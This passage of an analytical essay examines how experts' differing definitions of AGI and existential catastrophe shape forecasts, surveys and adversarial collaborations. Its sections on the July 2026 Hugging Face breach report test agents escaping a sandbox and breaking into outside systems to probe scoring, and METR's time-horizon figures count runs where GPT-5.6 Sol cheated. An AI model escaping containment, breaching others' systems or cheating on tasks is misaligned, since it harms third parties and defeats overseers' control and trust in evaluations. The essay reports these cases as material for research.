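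Forrester used results from the same page to reach its verdict, but it doesn't quite accept the same facts as ARC Prize. Forrester writes as though Astra had built its own software tools during the run that scored 62.7%, whereas ARC Prize observed that behavior in a separate setup in which Astra could execute code. ARC Prize also hasn't said whether Astra would qualify under Forrester's definition, so this isn't a clear case of two organizations labeling the same evidence differently.

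Forrester and Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, more likely disagree because they define AGI differently. Halperin told Roytburg that by Marcus's standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked an AI to transfer his old music playlists to another service, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Forrester could accept that account and still say that AGI has been achieved, because its description of competent AGI includes close supervision. But the disagreement may also reflect a difference between systems, since Halperin had tested GPT-5.6 and Forrester was judging Astra.

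We can't work out a definitional share from statements like these. The speakers chose to comment, and people with firm opinions are probably more likely to do so than people who would answer "it depends". Some also have an interest in the answer. Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra, and Huang promised 400,000 more in his announcement, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Forrester sells advice on AI and had predicted that the first stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Such interests make it harder to tell whether people are using the word as they normally would, though they don't make a verdict wrong.

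Contracts can also give companies a financial interest in whether a model is called AGI. Aguilera Briones describes terms announced in October 2025 under which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel of experts verified it. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Calling a model AGI therefore probably had smaller financial consequences for OpenAI in September than it would have had a year earlier.

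A study could avoid some of these problems by giving a random sample of experts the same file of evidence on Astra. The experts would say whether Astra is AGI, then predict how well it would do on several tasks the file doesn't cover. If experts who made the same predictions still disagreed about whether Astra is AGI, the likely reason would be that they define AGI differently.

### Letting a panel decide whether AGI exists

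Forecasters need a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived, even if its definition remains disputed. In a survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the panel's majority opinion as that rule. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The institute had in mind AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

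A panel vote gives the forecasting question a clear answer without anyone having to settle every borderline case in advance. It should also reduce the effect of forecasters' personal definitions, because someone who thinks AGI already exists still has to predict when most of the panel will agree.

But forecasters then have to guess how other people will use the word. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to surpass top professionals at nearly all desk work in 2030 and at the last few jobs in 2045. One thinks 60% of panelists will overlook the remaining exceptions and call the 2030 systems AGI, while the other thinks only 40% will. The first answers 2030 and the second answers 2045. Their dates are 15 years apart, even though they expect the same progress in AI and may even define AGI the same way themselves.

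The 80% is similarly ambiguous. A forecaster could give a low probability because AI might never become that capable, or because experts might keep arguing about the concept however capable AI becomes. Marti and colleagues found that people are poor at estimating how many others share their concepts, so these guesses about colleagues could add a good deal of noise. Asking panelists when they would personally say that AGI exists, alongside the question about the majority, would help separate the two reasons.

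### What people called the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI calls this "the Hugging Face incident" and describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its "intended scope". METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the events independently, and its report's title refers to the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Fried writes that the models "escaped from a sandbox" (a closed test environment) and breached Hugging Face's systems. A Fortune headline from August used the phrase "rogue AI attack".

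These descriptions differ in tone but don't contradict one another. The event could have been an incident, an escape, a breach and an attack all at once, since each word describes a different aspect of it. The choice of words may reflect how alarmed the writers were, or wanted to seem, more than how they define the terms.

Some labels also contain factual claims. Live Science describes several cases in which AI models "inadvertently hacked" outside networks. "Inadvertently" could mean that the developers didn't intend the hacking, which few people would dispute. It could also mean that the agents had no purpose in breaking in, but that would conflict with METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

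It would be more useful for research on AI risk to ask whether the breach was a "loss of control." After reading the same investigations, someone who applies the term whenever agents act outside their developer's limits would say yes, while someone who reserves it for situations that people can't reverse would say no. We can't tell from the public labels which meaning safety researchers have in mind, and many of those labels come from journalists.

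### Scoring the same runs in different ways

A definition can also affect a measurement before experts start arguing about it. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and counting them as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures.

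The highest value is at least 23 times the lowest. In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, while 270 hours is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, but the difference comes from the scoring rule, which doesn't change what the model did. By contrast, ARC Prize's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from separate runs, in which Astra could keep different information and so played differently.

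METR's three values show how a disagreement among experts could start, but they don't measure one, because METR calculated all three. An expert who quotes 11.3 hours and one who quotes 270 hours may seem to disagree about what the model did, when they have only decided differently whether cheating counts as completing a task.

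## Adversarial collaborations and the search for cruxes

Two experts who quote different time horizons for the same AI model could clear up the confusion by going through METR's scoring rules together. An adversarial collaboration makes this kind of conversation hard to avoid, because both sides must agree on a question, and on what evidence would bear on it, before they can test who is right. This gives them a good chance of noticing when they use a word differently.

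*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It followed a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other, so the institute recruited a smaller group and asked its members for much more time.

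### Eight weeks with one definition

The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how much experts disagree in general.

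All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, using the institute's narrow definition. Over the next eight weeks, they argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also read background material on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

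| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the skeptics' highest forecast was still below the concerned group's lowest. Forecasts within the concerned group also varied widely despite the shared definition, with the highest 23 times the lowest.

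Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians were beginning to respond. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to "AI takeover". Under the institute's definition, a takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe if enough people survive and the economy keeps going, so this participant's forecast went down. The forecast might not have changed under a definition that includes a permanent loss of human control.

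The group names also caused confusion. Many of the skeptics considered themselves concerned about AI. One of them, under the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. If a survey had asked whether the risk from AI is high, people from both groups could have said yes, and the answers would not have shown that the groups' median probabilities differed by a factor of more than 160.

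### How much a single answer could settle

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events observable by 2030. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 promising ideas into short forecasting questions, 33 in total, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. They also prepared four more detailed questions, which took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

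One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The table shows two participants' answers, again under aliases.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
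| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| METR finds these abilities by 2030 | 31.5% | 15% | 16.5 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if METR doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The study rated cruxes with two measures. One, value of information, is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Yael's forecast would rise by 7.6 points if METR found the abilities and fall by 3.5 if it didn't. On the study's logarithmic scale, this is about 1.35% of what Yael would gain from knowing for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The value is zero if the answer wouldn't change the person's forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the project's collection of data and code, a participant called Eve puts the risk at 3% and sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures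 at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast would stay the same with or without the attack.

Value of discrimination is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Yael and Blake would be 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 points apart after a no. To weight these two cases, the study needs a single probability of a yes. It converts each person's probability into odds, multiplies the two, takes the square root, and converts the result back, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

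0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points instead. They measure disagreement by what each person would gain, on a logarithmic score for forecasts, from switching to the other's view if the other were right. For probabilities p and q, the two gains add up to:

(p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The gap between Yael and Blake in log-odds is 1.13 now, 1.60 after a yes and 0.92 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 1.07, about 5.3% below the current gap, which matches the study's 5.35% apart from rounding. The researchers apparently applied this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points, which is on a different scale. On either calculation, the best crux is expected to close the gap by only about one point.

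Most of that narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. If METR finds the abilities, both forecasts rise, but Yael's rises by far more points. The question, or a short version that the institute also asked, was still the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

An imaginary case from the study shows how different a perfect crux would be. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know whether it happened, more than 99% of their disagreement disappears.

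The answers to some questions would be expected to drive the groups further apart. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median pair's disagreement would grow by about 10%, because the concerned participants would take the answer seriously and most skeptics would ignore it. Each group's most informative question about the period up to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

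If a crux closes 5% of the gap between two groups' forecasts, the remaining 95% can't simply be attributed to differing definitions. Everyone was forecasting the same written outcome, and each crux question covered only one event before 2030, while the forecasts ran to 2100. The skeptics' low initial forecasts also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently assign more than a 10% chance to moving to 1% or higher, because the average of their possible future forecasts has to equal their present one.

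The search was also unlikely to find a crux about meaning. For example, Yael and Blake might disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule is an existential catastrophe. No event before 2030 would settle that, and the institute had already decided the question for the purposes of the forecast.

### How the gap changes with the outcome

The institute also asked the participants about other outcomes. These answers are more useful for studying definitions because the same two groups gave probabilities for a narrow outcome and for broader ones. The table compares the group medians in percentage points and log-odds.

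| Outcome | Deadline | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, as the institute defined it | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 3.8 |
| AI causes at least one of a broad set of bad outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Same broad set | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 0.4 |

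The broad set consists of three outcomes caused by AI: human extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Participants gave the probability that none of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the institute subtracted the medians, 70% and 60%, from 100% to get the 30% and 40% in the last row.

When the question changes from existential catastrophe to the death of more than 60% of people, the gap between the groups' medians grows by 11 percentage points but shrinks in log-odds. The skeptics' median rises about eightfold and the concerned group's only 1.6-fold, but the concerned group's rises by more points because it started much higher. The result is similar with the medians from the beginning of the project, which give a log-odds gap of 5.8 for existential catastrophe, still well above the 3.8 for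 the second question.

Percentage points are more useful for comparing how many deaths each group expects, while log-odds are more useful for measuring how much evidence it would take to bring one group to the other's view. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 1% to 32% would require a ratio of about 47.

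The 2022 tournament shows a similar but weaker pattern. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which in that tournament required far fewer deaths, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The gap between the groups is larger for catastrophe than for extinction in percentage points (9.9 versus 2.6) but smaller in log-odds (1.8 versus 2.1).

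We can use these figures to estimate the effect a difference in definitions might have. In a hypothetical case, a concerned expert and a skeptic hold their groups' median views. The concerned expert counts any event that kills more than 60% of people as an existential catastrophe and gives a probability of 32%, while the skeptic keeps to the institute's definition and gives 0.12%.

| Definition | Gap in points | Share of the original gap removed | Gap in log-odds | Share of the original gap removed |
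|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses their own | 31.9 | | 6.0 | |
| Both use the institute's | 19.9 | 38% | 5.3 | 11% |
| Both count 60% deaths | 31 | 3% | 3.8 | 36% |

Differing definitions account for between 3% and 38% of the disagreement, so most of it remains in every case. Which definition brings the two closer depends on the scale. The calculation treats the institute's definition as a special case of the broader one, which is only roughly right, since humanity could also die out over more than five years. The two people in the calculation are also imaginary, and nobody asked the participants how they would use the term themselves. If the skeptic had the broader definition, the original gap would be only 19 points and would grow when both used the same definition.

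Rosenberg and colleagues draw attention to the last row of the first table, where the groups come closest. That row changes both the outcome and the deadline of the original question. The row above it changes only the outcome, keeping the deadline at 2100. In log-odds, this broader outcome reduces the gap from 5.3 to 1.9, about 70% of the total reduction. In percentage points, it widens the gap, which narrows only when the deadline also moves to 3023.

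But this doesn't show the effect of a later deadline alone, since the table has no forecast of the institute's narrow outcome over a thousand years. The groups also agree less about the long run than the figures of 30% and 40% suggest. The skeptics' median probability that none of the bad outcomes would happen was higher than the probability given by at least three quarters of the concerned group.

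The two groups also expect the bad outcomes at different times. The concerned group's medians are 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that, while the skeptics' are 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The skeptics' figures add up to more than 30% because the medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. James, a skeptic, said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If someone asked about "the risk from AI" without a deadline, a concerned participant thinking of this century and a skeptic thinking of the next thousand years could easily give similar answers.

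The groups' answers are more similar in relative terms for a broader outcome partly because it combines the outcomes they disagree about most with others that both groups take seriously. In the separate forecasts, the concerned group's median probability by 2100 is 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction and 3% for AI doing so unintentionally, while the skeptics' medians are 0.02% and 0.01%. The skeptics are more pessimistic about a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, with a median of 4% compared with the concerned group's 2%.

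The skeptics gave low estimates despite expecting AI to become powerful. The institute defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and said a panel of economists would decide whether AI had met that definition. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. With this definition, the two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century, though in an ordinary debate they might have spent a lot of time on when AGI will arrive.

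They disagreed much more about what would follow. The institute asked when AI would take over from people as the main influence on the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some skeptics expected that a "long tail" of important tasks would still require people, or that society would decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

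This question is the closest the study came to asking about a loss of human control with billions of people still alive. Some participants didn't regard the outcome it describes as bad, so they might not call it a catastrophe. Even if everyone called it one, the groups would probably still be far apart on the risk by 2100. At least half of the concerned group expected the change by 2045, while at least half of the skeptics didn't expect it for centuries.

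The survey therefore provides many of the probabilities needed to calculate a definitional share, but not the judgments about which outcomes count. The Forecasting Research Institute lists as a topic for further research how much its results would change with better questions or definitions.

### What participants imagined when they read a crux

The participants could also have understood the crux questions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues pass on a suggestion from Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless event that only technically meets the question's conditions.

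This disagreement could be about probabilities rather than definitions. Suppose two forecasters agree that the alarming event and the harmless one would both count as a yes. They also agree that the risk of an existential catastrophe would be 30% after the alarming event and 5% after the harmless one. One thinks a yes has an 80% chance of being alarming, so her forecast after a yes is 25%. The other puts that chance at 20%, so his is 10%. They disagree only about which event is more likely. Their disagreement would be definitional if one of them thought the harmless event didn't count as a yes.

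The comments on the METR question show signs of both problems. James wrote that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely"). He evidently thought this would count as a yes, and gave it as a reason not to worry much about that answer. Wesley, a concerned participant, said his answer "varies massively" with what it takes to resist shutdown, so he didn't know exactly what the condition covered.

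A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on an online forum was also confused about how the institute had operationalized several things. The reader thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others for frontier models designed for specialized hardware, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers. A forecaster with that criterion in mind would presumably consider a yes less likely and more alarming than a forecaster thinking of the easier criteria would.

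The institute asked the METR question twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability of a yes fell from 40% in the ten-minute version to 25% in the one-hour version. The skeptics' median stayed at 1%, but their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes rose from 0.25% to 1%. We can't tell whether the wording, the extra thought or the discussion in between caused these changes.

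Another question shows how a poor operationalization can hide a crux. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different final goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. The institute asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples by 2030. The question had no value of information for the median participant in either group. Wesley called his forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on what would count and who would judge. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that some questions may have scored badly because of their wording, even though the underlying idea mattered to participants.

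People could also understand "conditional" in two ways. If a question asks about the risk of catastrophe in a world where the United States has regulated AI, a forecaster can consider only the effect of the regulation, which may reduce the risk. Or the forecaster can infer that something alarming must have happened to make Congress act. Judging by participants' explanations, the researchers think most did the latter, but the question didn't specify which interpretation to use.

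The forecasts of economic growth leave much less room for such misunderstandings. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. Participants could answer this question without deciding what a catastrophe is or whether a system counts as AGI, so the 41-point gap must come almost entirely from substantive disagreement.

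They also disagreed about whether such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ten participants thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people can control very powerful AI, and others as a sign of dangerous AI to come. The group that was more worried at the start and the group that was less worried were both divided on this, so initial worry doesn't fully explain the split.

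### What adversarial collaborations usually achieve

Few people change sides in adversarial collaborations on other subjects either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects, most of them in the social sciences. About 34% of the scholars reported that they or their adversaries had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the other 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as "complicated". Tetlock also co-wrote the study on AI risk.

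Many of the complicated answers describe a better understanding of when each side is right. One scholar said the studies had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does. An arbiter, who mediated between the two sides, had seen results in which both were "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". One project the researchers contacted, about whether political conservatives or extremists think more rigidly, has a title that ends "The Answer Depends on the Question".

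Such results can resolve a disagreement that comes from a missing qualification. Isch and colleagues mention one researcher who finds that people overestimate their abilities and others who find that people underestimate them. Both findings could be right if they concern different abilities or different people, in which case the claims only sound contradictory.

Isch and colleagues also think that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because scholars use the same word for different things, or measure the same thing in different ways, and never clarify what they disagree about. One participant recalled that the two sides first discovered that they had operationalized their variables differently. But the survey didn't record how many of the 13 disputes involved such differences, or how much disagreement remained after the scholars found them, so it illustrates how definitions can cause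 disagreement but can't be used to estimate how much they cause.

Participants in the study on AI risk had less opportunity to make this kind of discovery about the main question, because the institute had fixed the definition of existential catastrophe before the discussions began. In many of the other projects, the adversaries argued at length over how to measure things. The fixed definition made the forecasts comparable, but it also meant that participants did not need to find out how the other group would have used the term.

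The survey's figures on changed beliefs are not very reliable. All the scholars who replied had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the figures leave out collaborations that broke down, perhaps because the two sides couldn't agree on what to measure. The scholars also judged their own open-mindedness. Five complained that their adversaries hadn't changed their minds enough, and nobody said that the results had supported the other side more. The AI study measured changes in belief more reliably because it recorded forecasts at the beginning and at the end.

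Isch and colleagues recommend that collaborators write down their beliefs, and what would follow from different results, before a project starts. In a collaboration on AI risk, each participant could also give a probability of "existential catastrophe" in their own sense of the term and label which of a set of vignettes fit it, before seeing anyone else's definition. If participants repeated both tasks after eight weeks, researchers could see how much the discussion had changed their expectations and their use of the term.

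## Asking experts to restate each other's positions

Two people may still misunderstand each other's views after eight weeks of argument. A restatement test checks for this by having one of them express the other's view. In the simplest version, they revise the restatement until the person who holds the view accepts it. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that a critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way".

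This version measures whether the holder of a view recognizes it in someone else's words. It needs no judges, and the holder can correct mistakes immediately. But acceptance means little if the restatement repeats the disputed word. If one expert says that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and another repeats the sentence, the first will accept it even if the two apply the phrase to different outcomes. Restating the view without the phrase works better, as in Chalmers's method of elimination. A speaker who also had permanent disempowerment in mind would have a reason to object to "You think AI could kill everyone." People may also accept a poor paraphrase out of politeness.

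### Imitating the other side

In an ideological Turing test, judges try to tell people who sincerely hold a position from people who are only imitating it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version on the website Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested that he join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

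Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a large written version of this test, with data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were sincere, with a bonus for correct guesses. These readers did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party.

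This could mean that the two sides understand each other well, or that the task was too easy. One statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the imitations differed from the sincere statements in ways that readers missed. Readers also couldn't ask questions, which Caplan's design allows. A commenter pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and doubted that writing a paragraph is much harder.

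Brand and colleagues tested how well people could argue for the side they opposed. They recruited 600 people in the UK from opposite sides of three debates and asked for three reasons that someone on each side might give. A separate group of 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The table shows the results for arguments that people wrote for the side they opposed, as rated by members of that side. An argument passed the relative test if its rating at least matched the rounded average for that side's own arguments. It passed the absolute test if raters chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

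| Writers | Position they argued for | Passed relative test | Passed absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | For the vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | Against the vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Brexit supporters | Against Brexit | 64% | 46% |
| Brexit opponents | For Brexit | 66% | 44% |

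The vegans' two results differ so much because non-vegans rated even their own side's arguments only 4.49 on average. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. They made the imitations more convincing by removing insults and putting everything in the first person, so the test measured what people said more than how they said it.

People who said they often researched the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass, so time spent in discussion is not good evidence of understanding. Those who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral, but this correlation doesn't show which came first. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) ran an experiment in which some of their 203 participants defended the opposing side, to test whether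 this reduced hostility.

An ideological Turing test can easily miss a difference in definitions. Suppose a skeptic imitates a worried expert and writes that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe because companies are racing to build systems they can't control. The skeptic takes "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, while the judges also count permanent disempowerment. The judges will read the phrase in their own sense and find nothing wrong. To discover the difference, they would need to ask a question such as whether a comfortable life under AI rule would count as an existential catastrophe.

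### Asking whether two sentences mean the same

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess studied meanings more directly. In the 1930s he attended the seminars of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who tried to state their positions precisely and reworded them whenever they found they had read them differently. Murphy (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describes how Naess came to doubt that people usually have a precise meaning in mind. He also objected that philosophers relied on intuition for claims about how ordinary people use words, and he began to question those people instead. When he asked non-philosophers what truth is, he identified about 37 theories in their answers and concluded that there is no single common-sense view of truth.

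Naess's later questionnaires asked people to compare sentences, typically with questions like "when you read P, did you take this to mean Q?" For example, researchers could show experts the sentence "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" and ask whether they took it to mean "AI will kill all humans". Naess considered one sentence more precise than another if it allowed only some of the other's possible interpretations. The second sentence is more precise in this sense because it excludes disempowerment, which the first allows.

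Naess also wanted to know how precise a person's meaning is. If researchers keep offering more precise versions of what someone said, the person eventually can't choose between them. Someone who says "noonish" probably has no opinion on whether that includes 12:14 but not 12:15. Naess called the point at which people become undecided their "definiteness of intention". An expert may be sure that extinction is an existential catastrophe but have no settled view about disempowerment. That expert's definition is less complete than that of colleagues who count disempowerment, rather than different from it, and a survey that forces a yes or no answer would hide this.

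His group worked on a large scale. Herman Tennessen, for instance, found six concepts of "private enterprise" in Norwegian newspapers, classified 7,667 uses of the term by concept, and analyzed the results by political party and profession.

Other philosophers were skeptical. According to Murphy, one critic called the method "counting noses" and complained that Naess hadn't explained what it means for two sentences to be synonymous. Stephen Toulmin imagined a survey in which 25.8% of people think that two and two make five, which wouldn't change arithmetic. These objections matter less for research on AI experts, which only needs to establish how the experts use a term, not what it really means. Naess (2005) himself raises a more practical problem in *Synonymity questionnaires in use*, noting that the wording of the questionnaires and other details of the procedure influence the results.

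### Restating arguments about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute included a restatement exercise in its adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants. In the video calls, paired participants had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. At the end of the project, the institute surveyed all participants, asking for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings.

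| Argument | Named by its own side | Named by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For lower risk** | | |
| Many things would have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for high risk is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People can probably control dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm many people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
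| **For higher risk** | | |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to new technology | Yes | Yes |
| AI is progressing quickly | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence) | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Yes | Yes |
| Developers have incentives to be careless | Yes | Yes |
| Many things would have to go right | Yes | No |
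| Powerful technology that people don't understand is risky in itself | No | Yes |

Each side named 6 arguments of its own. The concerned group reproduced 4 of the skeptics' arguments, and the skeptics reproduced 5 of the concerned group's. The real overlap may be larger, because these counts depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. For example, a concerned participant wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to", which resembles one of the two skeptical arguments that her group seems to have missed. The skeptics mentioned the need for caution about unlikely disasters much more often than the concerned group did.

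Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that both groups could summarize the other side well. They took this, along with the long hours and the choice of participants, as "moderate evidence" that neither misunderstanding nor a lack of engagement explained why the disagreement persisted.

The researchers judged the match themselves, and they knew which group had written each answer. They could have removed the names and asked outside experts to guess which answers were sincere, as in an ideological Turing test. Some participants might have done well on such a test. Blake, a skeptic, apparently was writing from the other side's point of view when he complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

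The survey also asked for the best arguments, not the ones the other side relied on most. A skeptic who thought an argument was bad could therefore leave it out, even if it mattered a great deal to the concerned group.

Nobody asked participants directly whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group misunderstood their arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to achieve.

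The main limitation for research on definitions is that participants restated arguments, not definitions. A few answers touch on the meaning of terms, though. Stella, a concerned participant, listed as one of the skeptics' points that arguments for AI risk use "vague, ambiguous concepts" such as intelligence. Another concerned participant, Wesley, wrote that "if a few survived that wouldn't trigger the resolution criteria", but the institute's definition also covers an unrecoverable collapse that some people survive. Many other answers mention only extinction, so some participants may have been thinking of a narrower outcome than the one they were supposed to forecast.

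### How correct restatements can hide different definitions

Ana and Ben, the imaginary experts from the first section, could easily pass this kind of test even though they define "existential catastrophe" differently. Ana counts only extinction, while Ben also counts a permanent loss of human control. Ana argues that an existential catastrophe is unlikely because people live in so many remote places that AI systems would struggle to kill them all. Ben argues that it is likely because companies will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can take the power back. Each can repeat the other's argument in a way the other accepts.

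A researcher then describes a world in which AI systems hold all political power forever and eight billion people live comfortably. Ben calls this an existential catastrophe and Ana doesn't. Their summaries of each other's positions were accurate but didn't reveal this disagreement, because both summaries used the phrase "existential catastrophe" without explaining it.

They may even think less of each other's reasoning as a result. Ben wonders why Ana keeps talking about remote places, since AI systems don't have to kill anyone to take control. Ana wonders why Ben thinks a loss of power would kill everyone. Each argument makes sense for the outcome its author has in mind, but the other expert judges it as an argument about a different outcome.

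### Predicting how someone else will label a case

Researchers can test whether experts understand each other's definitions by asking one expert to predict how another will label a set of cases. The score is the share of labels predicted correctly. The table reuses the six vignettes and the first two experts from the section on hypothetical outcomes, with invented predictions. The question is again whether each outcome is an existential catastrophe.

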